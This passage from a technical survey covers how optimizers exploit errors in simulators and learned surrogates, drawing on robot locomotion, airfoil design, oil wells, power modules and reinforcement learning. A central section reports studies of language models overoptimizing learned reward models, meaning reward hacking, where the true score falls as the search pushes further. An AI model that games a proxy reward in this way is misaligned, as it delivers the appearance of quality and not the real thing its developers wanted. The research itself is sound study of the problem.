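But this is weaker evidence against fidelity than the title suggests. Spot comes with its own walking controller, which turns a speed command into leg movements. The manufacturer keeps that controller's workings secret, so the dynamic simulator used a different one. The kinematic simulator assumed only that the robot moves roughly as commanded, which was close to true at the permitted speeds of up to half a metre per second. The kinematic simulator left out more, but was probably more accurate about what the policy could affect. The robot also took more direct routes when the team recorded 6,000 differences between commanded and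 actual speeds and added similar errors in training.

The extra training could also do little harm, because the policy could only choose speeds that the real robot could follow. Truong and colleagues accept that their method would not work for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers, where the difficulty lies in the contact forces.

*Too Much of a Good Thing*, the 2026 position paper on training that doesn't search hard enough, is about walking, and its main technical argument concerns heavy robots. Early in training, a policy tries random joint positions, and a controller pushes each joint towards its target with a force proportional to its distance from the target. If a robot is scaled up by a factor c, the controller has to be about c⁴ times as stiff to hold it up, but the motors' maximum torque grows only as c³. A robot twice as large needs about 16 times the stiffness but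 has only eight times the torque. Small random movements then push the motors to their limits, and the policy learns little from those movements.

The paper proposes training in two simulators. The first has no joint friction, delays or torque limits, so a policy can learn a gait easily. A second policy then learns to reproduce the gait's movements in a simulator that engineers have carefully matched to the hardware. Apptronik used this method for its humanoid robot Apollo, and the resulting policy controlled the real robot without further training. This shows that the method can work, but the paper doesn't compare it with training in the accurate simulator from the start. The method still needs the accurate simulator because, if the first policy depends on impossible torque, the second has to find another way to make the same movement or fail in simulation.

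Neither these studies nor Singh's ANYmal D experiments increased simulator accuracy and the amount of search together. In Singh's experiments, policies trained in simulators that predicted motion better were often worse.

### Reward models of different sizes

The most thorough experiment on this question uses language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Optimizers use it the way they use a physical simulator, for quick scores that become unreliable far from the data. But no conservation law limits a reward model's errors, so it is most like a surrogate fitted entirely to examples.

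In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied both the size of the reward model and the strength of the search. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

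They measured search strength by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original one. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning (RL), the gold score R followed these curves:

R_bon(d) = d(α − β d)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The parameter α sets the initial gain from searching, and β sets how strongly further search reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if a proxy learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, the search will keep making answers longer even when that no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

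The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9, and the gold score there is 0.9. Cutting β to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 6 and doubles the best score to 1.8. The optimizer can now reach a KL divergence of 36, four times the earlier value, before the gold score starts to fall. Past that point the score still falls, returning to zero at d = 12.

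Gao and colleagues found that as proxies grew larger, β shrank smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The gold score peaked later and higher, but more optimization still eventually lowered it. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model did not make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

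Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a proxy's accuracy on held-out data predicts how much optimization it can withstand, regardless of the mix of model size and data that produced that accuracy. The study's main limitation is that the gold score comes from a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so if all these networks differ from real people in the same way, the difference doesn't show up as an error.

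### Later work on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. But a different curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not mean much. The rise and fall is better established, and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

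*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) casts doubt on held-out accuracy as a guide to training results. It studies reward models that write out a judgment, with or without reasoning first. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed test data, but language models trained against them usually turned out worse. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones. Larger reward models still helped, even when they were bigger than the language model being trained. As in the ANYmal D result, size improved the outcome, but a better score on the standard test did not guarantee a better outcome.

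Combining a better reward with a larger trained model can also reduce reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. A reward that took the correct answer into account reduced hacking, and larger models reduced it further. In the best combination, with 32 billion parameters and clean data, the hacking rate was still 11.9 percent.

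Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from optimization is at most

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Increasing K beyond roughly ln(pM) brings no further gain, because the data contain too little information about which answers are good. Doubling the usable KL divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

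The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If p is 1, this 500-fold increase in data raises the theoretical limit by only 37 percent. The best gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, which explained at least 97 percent of its variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish steeply.

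This rule may not apply to physical simulators. In the model used by Aouad and colleagues, learning that one answer is good gives no information about an answer that isn't in any comparison. But the same physics applies to different designs, so a few measurements of drag can correct a drone simulator's predictions for every fast flight, including flights nobody has tested. A surrogate or learned simulator without built-in physics has less of this advantage.

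Researchers can also retrain the reward model on new answers as the search proceeds. Using their fitted curve and some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a search into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a simulated gold standard. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

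### Which exploits disappeared?

A better simulator removed an exploit when it included the specific penalty that the earlier one lacked. The best wing section found with ADflow had no shocks at Mach 0.8 because ADflow calculates the drag that shocks cause. With the detailed motor model, the running policy no longer relied on impossible torque. This is the only one of these fixes that researchers then tested on hardware.

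An exploit can change form or reappear when a simulator is made more accurate. Checkerboards became finer when the grid did, and they could return with nine-node elements once engineers penalized the alternatives. In the reward-model experiments, the gold score still fell, but only under a stronger search. In the sine-curve example, an extreme case, a simulator millions of times as accurate within the tested range led to exactly the same bad choice.

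Nobody has run the tests that would settle whether several suspected exploits really are exploits. The ETH team did not try the flutter in a full fluid simulation or in a pool, and Adler and colleagues did not test XFOIL's thickest wing sections in a wind tunnel. Gao and colleagues built a series of increasingly accurate simulators, searched each one with increasing strength, and measured the real result every time, but none of the physical studies did the same. The Brussels swarm experiment would be a good place to start, because its robots, arena and automatic scoring already exist. Adding two or three simulators with progressively better physics would show whether greater accuracy delays or prevents the decline in the real robots' performance.

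## Can search be kept inside the checked range, or can checking follow the search?

Engineers who can't make a simulator accurate everywhere can keep the search inside the range where the simulator has been compared with experiments, or they can let it leave that range and run new tests wherever it goes. Both strategies have worked in published cases. The first misses good designs outside the range, and the second requires real tests, some of them on designs that may break.

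### Limiting what the optimizer may propose

The simplest way to keep a search inside the tested range is to forbid candidates outside it, as the ETH team did when it capped the stroke frequency of its robotic fish. This requires no estimate of the simulator's error, but someone has to know which variable to cap. The ETH team knew because an earlier search had converged on the flutter.

Engineers can also choose training data that resemble what the optimizer will propose. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour, 2026) does this for an oil well in fractured rock. Lowering the pressure at the bottom of the well draws oil out faster but also lets the surrounding rock squeeze the cracks shut, so less oil flows later. The optimizer chooses a schedule of about 20 pressures. Each must stay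 between a minimum and a maximum, and the change from one pressure to the next is also limited.

Valiyev and colleagues first trained a surrogate on pressure schedules that fell in a straight line with added noise. Its predictions were off by 1 to 3 percent for the schedules where the searches began and by more than 5 percent for those where they ended. They then trained it on schedules more like the optimizer's own, which combined declines with level stretches. The errors dropped below 2 percent for the starting schedules and below 5 percent for the final ones. In three problem cases, the search with the surrogate still ended at a noticeably different schedule from the search with the full simulator. They attribute this mainly to schedules near the edge of the training data.

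A search with the surrogate takes a minute or two, while about 500 runs of the full simulator take one to two days. But this comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the training data. At 5 to 18 minutes per run, the typical 50 to 150 training runs would take between 4 and 45 hours one after another, so the surrogate may save little time on a single search. All the errors are also measured against the full simulator, not against oil production from a real well.

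### Penalizing uncertainty

A softer limit lets the optimizer propose anything but deducts points where the simulator is likely to be wrong. If u(x) is an estimate of the uncertainty about candidate x, the optimizer maximizes

Ŝ(x) − λu(x)

where λ sets the size of the deduction. A common way to estimate u is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree.

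The invented response x − x²/20 shows how this can fail. Suppose an engineer has noisy tests from x = 0 to x = 1, fits several straight lines through the origin to different samples of them, and searches up to x = 20. The slopes average about 0.96, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.01. At x = 20 the lines predict a response of about 19, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, but the real response is 0. With the penalty, the score becomes (0.96 − 0.01λ)x. This is also a straight line, so the optimizer still chooses x = 20 if λ is below 96 and chooses x = 0 if λ is above 96. The real response at x = 0 is also 0, and no value of λ leads to the best choice, x = 10.

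The disagreement among these lines measures how precisely the data determine the slope. It contains no information about the bend, because none of the lines can bend. Models with the same form and training set can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their agreement is least informative far from the data, where the penalty is needed most. In the learned simulator of the ANYmal D robot, the disagreement was 6.6 to 31 times too small.

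An uncertainty estimate can be better if it comes from physics instead of from a set of similar models. Cook, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization under turbulence model uncertainty for aerospace design*, study airflow simulations that replace the details of turbulence with a simplified formula. They push the formula's description of turbulence towards five physically possible extremes, run the simulation with each, and use the range of results as the uncertainty estimate. This range doesn't depend on how many experiments anyone has done.

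The same turbulence formula can be wrong in opposite directions. For one standard wing section, it predicted a stall at a tilt of 12 degrees to the air, but the real wing stalled at about 18. For another, it underestimated the stall. The range of predictions from the five variants accounted for the discrepancy in both cases.

Cook and colleagues maximize the worst of a design's five scores across the variants. They do not subtract the range from the score, because that can favour designs that perform consistently badly. Suppose design A scores between 8 and 10 across the variants, and design B scores between 3.0 and 3.2. Subtracting five times the range from the average gives −1 for A and 2.1 for B, so B wins. The worst scores are 8 for A and 3 for B, so A wins under Cook and colleagues' method.

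Cook and colleagues applied this to a diffuser, a widening channel that slows air down and raises its pressure. A diffuser works less well when air separates from its walls. The worst-case search produced a shape on which the air stayed attached in all five variants, so its performance depended less on the turbulence formula. However, each candidate takes five simulations instead of one, and the evidence that the shape is better comes from the same perturbed simulations. They also apply the perturbations equally throughout the flow, so the estimate may be too cautious in places where the formula works well. The range covers only errors from the turbulence formula, not errors that all five variants share, such as leaving out a wall's vibration.

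### Hiding doubtful physics in noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed making the doubtful parts of a simulator too unreliable to exploit. Suppose a controller scores 10 if it relies on exactly how a simulated robot rebounds from a wall, and 7 if it doesn't. If the simulator varies the rebound at random, so that relying on it works in half the trials and scores 0 in the rest, the average score for relying on it falls to 5, and selection favors controllers that don't.

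To use the method, an engineer first lists the interactions between robot and surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Jakobi calls these the base set. The simulator models them roughly, with enough random variation from trial to trial to cover the modelling errors. The engineer then varies everything else so much that no controller can succeed reliably by depending on it. Jakobi hypothesizes that controllers that still succeed reliably will work on the real robot, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is.

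Two robots supported this approach in 1997. One was a small wheeled robot that performed a simple memory task, and the other steered towards a triangle rather than a square under very noisy conditions. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a later, harder test on a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. An accurate simulator would have had to calculate what happens when the legs collide or the belly drags along the ground. Jakobi left out these calculations because neither event happens when the robot walks well.

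The simulator calculates the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its four legs, and it gives a leg more weight the closer it is to the ground. Suppose each leg moves 0.1 units. Two legs push the robot forward from 80 percent of the way down, while the other two swing back into position at 20 percent. The speed is then

0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't slow a robot down. But lifting the swinging legs all the way raises the speed to 0.16, while keeping all four legs equally low gives a speed of zero. The optimizer therefore gains most by lifting the legs that move the wrong way, as a real walker must. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot.

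Jakobi's simulator was badly wrong about most movements, but mainly in ways that made poor walking score poorly. He could arrange this because he knew what good walking looks like. Someone searching for a gait nobody has imagined can't divide the physics into relevant and irrelevant parts so easily. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gives no general method for choosing what to randomize and how, so the technique often needs many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning. Jakobi also warns that with too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

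### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

In the transferability approach, Mouret and colleagues use real tests to determine where the simulator is reliable. They tried it on the quadruped whose simulated gaits did so badly in reality. The approach assumes that the simulator, though wrong about many gaits, is accurate for some that work well.

The optimizer's two objectives are the distance the robot covers in simulation and transferability, an estimate of how closely the real robot's path would match the simulated one.

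1. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 40 gaits and runs each in simulation.
2. It describes each gait by three results of the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre, and the direction the robot faces at the end.
3. From the real tests so far, it estimates each gait's transferability. Tests of gaits with similar descriptions count for more.
4. It keeps the gaits that no other gait beats on both objectives, fills the remaining places with the next best, and creates new gaits by varying them.
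5. Every 20 generations, the experimenters run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one most different from the rest of the population. The difference between the real and simulated paths becomes a new data point for step 3.
6. After 200 generations, and so about 10 real tests, they take the gait that covers the most simulated distance among those above a chosen level of transferability.

Keeping both objectives prevents the algorithm from fixing the trade-off between distance and reliability too early. A gait with a doubtful prediction of 1,400 millimetres and one with a reliable prediction of 1,000 millimetres can both survive, because neither is better on both objectives.

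One could instead use the ten tests to fit a surrogate that predicts real distance directly. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, because the surrogate would have to learn the mechanics of a walking robot from a handful of trials. The simulator already contains those mechanics, and a simple rule may be enough to tell when to distrust it. For example, many simulators make a robot bounce unrealistically high when it hits the ground, and a height limit would catch every such case.

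Mouret and colleagues compared the approach with four alternatives, running each at least ten times.

| Method | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Transferability approach, about 10 real tests | Best, and close to the simulated distance |
| Search directly on the robot, 20 real tests | Significantly worse than the transferability approach |
| Surrogate fitted to real distances | Better than simulation alone, no significant gain over direct search |
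| Simulation, then 10 steps of adjustment on the robot | Better than simulation alone, much worse than the transferability approach |
| Simulation alone | Large reality gap |

The approach beat direct search with about half as many real tests, so the simulator was worth using despite its errors. A second experiment, in which a robot had to find its way through a T-shaped maze, gave similar results.

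The quadruped was an easy case, as Mouret and colleagues acknowledge, because it had two parameters and many good gaits. Their method estimates transferability from a weighted average of the measured mismatches, so the estimate can never be worse than the worst mismatch measured so far. If the first few tests happen to go well, the algorithm predicts that every gait will transfer well until it tests one that fails. But the estimate depends on three descriptions of the robot's behaviour, not on the controller's parameters, so a controller with 50 parameters would not necessarily need many more tests.

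### What a restricted search gives up

The transferability approach did not find the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres, and it may never have had much chance of finding it. Mouret and colleagues expect the best real gaits, like the best simulated ones, to be finely tuned, which makes them hard to predict. Any method that avoids unpredictable solutions will therefore tend to avoid some of the best ones.

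Restrictions based on custom can also exclude good solutions. Engineers usually lower the pressure in an oil well according to a fixed plan, often a steady decline. Searches with the full simulator found that the pressure does not always decline in the best schedules, and an earlier study by the same group found that such schedules can do significantly better than the usual plans. A rule that the pressure may never rise would have excluded them. The robotic fish that Lin and colleagues trained in a detailed fluid simulation learned to accelerate with rapid tail beats, which a low enough cap on tail-beat frequency would have prevented.

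Nobody builds the excluded designs, so this loss usually goes unmeasured. It matters little if the tested range contains plenty of good solutions, as it did for the quadruped, but much more if engineers are using an optimizer because they have exhausted the familiar designs.

### Testing the winner and searching again

To keep those designs available, engineers can leave the search unrestricted and test what it finds. They build or simulate the proposed optimum, add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and search again.

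With the invented response, one extra test can be enough, but only if the surrogate can represent what the tests show. Using the straight line, the optimizer chooses x = 20, where a test gives a response of 0 instead of the predicted 19. If the engineer then fits a curve of the form ax − bx² to this result and to a test at x = 1, where the response is 0.95, the fit gives a = 1 and b = 0.05. This is the exact formula, so the next search chooses x = 10. If the engineer instead refits a straight line through the origin, its slope is still slightly positive, at 0.002, so the optimizer chooses x = 20 again.

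*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, published in October 2026, tests this loop on a realistic problem, the design of power modules that switch large currents in electric vehicles. The chips sit on a ceramic plate with a layer of copper on each side. The layers expand by different amounts when heated, which bends the module, stresses the ceramic and strains the solder. The optimizer chooses three layer thicknesses and one of four ceramics.

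A full simulation of one design takes about three hours, so the study fitted surrogates to 48 simulated designs and kept 12 more for testing. Two optimizers then searched the surrogates. In 82 percent of the best trade-offs found by one optimizer and about 68 percent of those found by the other, at least one layer was within 1 percent of its minimum or maximum thickness, where the training data were sparsest.

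The surrogate for bending was accurate even there, with an average error of 0.5 percent. The search found a design that bent 4.8 percent less than any of the original 60. The surrogate's predictions for ceramic stress were much too optimistic. The study added the checked designs to the training data and repeated the search twice.

| | First search | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
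| Designs in the training data | 48 | 61 | 69 |
| Lowest stress, predicted by the surrogate | 9.6 MPa | 11.7 MPa | 11.6 MPa |
| Stress of the same designs in the full simulation | 13.0 MPa | 13.0 MPa | 12.9 MPa |
| Underestimate | 26% | 10% | 10% |

For designs that balanced all three goals, one round reduced the error from 13–17 percent to 1–3 percent. At the extremes, the first round removed more than half the error and the second removed almost none.

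The designs hardly improved. One of the original 60 had a stress of 10.6 megapascals, so an engineer who cared only about stress would have done better to pick that design than to use any of the three searches. After the first round, the surrogate's lowest predicted stress was above 10.6 megapascals, so its predictions gave no sign that a better design existed.

Testing only the designs that a surrogate ranks highest corrects it where it is too optimistic but not where it is too pessimistic, because nobody tests the designs it ranks low. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a retailer that uses a simulator to decide how much stock to order. If a shop sells everything it ordered, the sales data show that customers wanted at least that much, but not whether they would have bought more. Recalibrating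 the simulator with the same kind of data won't help.

The remedy is to test some candidates that the simulator does not recommend, which usually costs money. Parikh and colleagues simulated a fleet of vending machines and found that such testing often wasn't worth the cost. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no method of collecting data beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, recalibrating from ordinary sales was sometimes best. Deliberate experiments did best in most scenarios where demand changed at many machines.

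The power-module study also shows the limits of checking one program with another. The stress in the full simulation changed by up to 16 percent when the module was divided into smaller pieces for the calculation, so the remaining 10 percent error may not come from the surrogate at all. The surrogate's bending predictions were within about 0.5 percent of the full simulation's, but the simulation differed by 15 percent from measurements on real modules at the final stage of manufacture. Further rounds would bring the surrogate closer to the simulation without reducing that 15 percent. The checks took about 23 runs of three hours each, compared with 60 for the original data.

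### Trust regions

Testing only the final winner puts no limit on how far each search can follow the surrogate, so an expensive test may be wasted on an absurd design. A more careful method limits how far the optimizer can move between checks and adjusts that limit according to how accurate the last prediction was. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) adapted this method from a standard technique in mathematical optimization. Let f be the accurate score and a the approximate one. If the engineer wants to maximize the score, the method works as follows.

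1. At the current design xₖ, calculate f and its slope. Correct the approximation so that it has the same value and slope there: aₖ(xₖ) = f(xₖ) and ∇aₖ(xₖ) = ∇f(xₖ).
2. Find the step s that most improves aₖ, with a length of at most Δₖ. The designs within this distance form the trust region.
3. Calculate f at the new design and compare the actual gain with the predicted one:

   r = (f(xₖ + s) − f(xₖ)) / (aₖ(xₖ + s) − f(xₖ))

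4. Move to the new design if f has improved there. Otherwise stay.
5. Shrink the region if r is below about 0.1, enlarge it if r is above about 0.75, and otherwise keep it at the length of the last step. Return to step 1.

The correction in step 1 can be simple. If the accurate program gives 12 for the current design and the faster one gives 10, the engineer multiplies the faster program's result by 1.2 and lets this factor change linearly with distance from that design, at the rate that makes the corrected slope match the accurate program's slope there.

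The method can find the best point of the invented response even when it approximates that response with a straight line. The run in the table starts at x = 1 with a region of 4, doubles the region after a good prediction, and halves the step after a bad one.

| Current x | Longest step | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | Move, double |
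| 5 | 8 | 13 | 4.0 | 0.8 | Move, keep |
| 13 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | Stay, halve |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Move, keep |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Stay, halve |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.2 | 0 | Stay, halve |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Move, finish |

At x = 10 the slope is zero, so the search stops at the true optimum. The straight line works here because the engineer checks every step and replaces the line after each move. This takes six different values of x.

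Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the slope of the accurate score f gets as close to zero as one likes. The accurate score must be smooth and must not improve without limit. The approximation must match its value and slope at each current design, and the approximation's curvature must stay within fixed bounds. Each step must also achieve at least a fixed fraction of the improvement predicted by a straight-line extrapolation. The approximation can be poor everywhere else, but the search will then take more steps.

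Reaching a point of zero slope is a much weaker result than finding the best design. The quadruped's simulated map has four main peaks, and the method could stop at the top of any of them. Requiring smoothness is also a real restriction, because a foot that suddenly slips makes the score jump.

The ratio r falls only when the approximation overestimates the gain. If the real gain is larger than predicted, the region grows, because the aim is to find improvements, not to predict accurately in general. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest that r could also guide the choice of simulator. If r is high, a simulator that needs less computation might be enough, and if r is low, a more accurate one may be worth the extra computation.

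In this method, the "true" score usually comes from a finer simulator. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, describes such high-fidelity models as approximations of the physics that take too much computation to run at every step of a search. The proof therefore guarantees progress towards a design that scores well in the finer simulator, even if it scores well because of that simulator's errors.

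Real experiments could in principle take its place, but measuring the slopes would require many tests. Measuring them directly means changing each variable slightly and testing again, so a design with 40 variables would need 41 tests per move. Measurement noise would also hide small differences between those tests. The framework allows somewhat inaccurate slopes, and some versions match only the value, but real tests would still be expensive in either case.

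### Training a simulator against its worst errors

Policies trained in a learned simulator can go wrong in situations that its training data barely cover. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a training method that, like Haftka's antioptimization, deliberately looks for the model's weaknesses. They want the simulator M̂ that minimizes

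max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here M is the real environment and V_π is the total score of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. This simulator is trained to minimize its largest error in predicting any policy's total score, whereas an ordinary learned simulator is trained to minimize its average error on recorded data.

Finding that policy looks hard, but Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at most

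γ × L × E*

E* is the largest total prediction error that any policy can accumulate in the real environment, with later errors discounted. The discount factor per step is γ, just below 1, and L limits how much a small change in the predicted situation can change the future score. If the simulator is off by at most 0.01 at every step, γ is 0.99 and L is 2, then E* is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and the gap is at most 1.98.

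The bound suggests an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error. The algorithm trains a policy to seek out real situations that the simulator predicts badly, records what happens there, retrains the simulator on the new data and repeats.

In one experiment, Dann and colleagues compared simulators learned from two kinds of data, each collected over a million steps in the real environment. One method sought out the simulator's errors, while the other used a policy that pursued the normal reward. They then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator. The policies trained with the error-seeking data came close to the best possible real score on all four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while those trained with the ordinary data failed on three. A policy that pursues reward stops visiting situations where it does badly, so its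 data may leave out the failures that a new policy needs to learn about. The recording of ANYmal D had the same gap, since it contained no falls.

A second experiment compared prediction errors on five tasks. In difficult situations, such as contact with the ground, the new method's errors were smaller by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This comparison is less convincing because the ordinary simulator was trained only on the initial data, which under-represented the difficult situations, so some of the improvement may come simply from having more data about them.

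The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulated. On hardware, an error-seeking policy would drive a robot into falls, collisions and its joint limits, where learned simulators tend to be least accurate. A million steps at 50 per second would also take more than five hours of continuous motion. The guarantees for a simulator trained on a given dataset hold only if the data cover the situations a policy might reach. Otherwise, Dann and colleagues write, "the guarantee is void."

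### When real tests are dangerous or impossible

If a failed test could destroy the system, testing wherever the search goes may lose more than the search can gain. Parikh and colleagues prove that an operator can't detect a change in the effect of an untried action without sometimes trying it, and that trying it loses value if the action is worse and nothing has changed. A company that experiments without a limit can go bankrupt, and improving the simulator afterward won't reverse that.

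They propose a budget for such losses, but the operator has to calculate the losses with the recalibrated simulator. The budget limits the real loss if the system has not changed. If the simulator is wrong about the action, the calculated loss may be wrong too, so the budget protects least against the errors the experiment is meant to find.

Staying inside the tested range is then the safer choice if that range contains an acceptable solution, but sometimes it doesn't. With reactor steel, for example, experiments can't reach the highest neutron doses of interest in a reasonable time. An optimizer looking for a better steel would have to propose candidates for untested conditions, and nobody could check its choice before the next decision was due.

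A sudden change in the physics can defeat both strategies even when tests are possible. Ten trials on one side of a boundary provide little evidence about the other side, so a learned map of where to trust the simulator may wrongly extend across it. A trust region would shrink after a bad step, but on a full-size bridge or a crewed aircraft that step might cause an accident.

Engineers in this position can sometimes test the doubtful part by itself and then extrapolate to the whole system, as Oliver and colleagues allow. A team that can't risk flying an aircraft beyond its stall could measure the airflow over a model of its wing in a wind tunnel. Testing a part alone doesn't show how the parts affect one another, and such an interaction, between the wind and the moving deck, destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.
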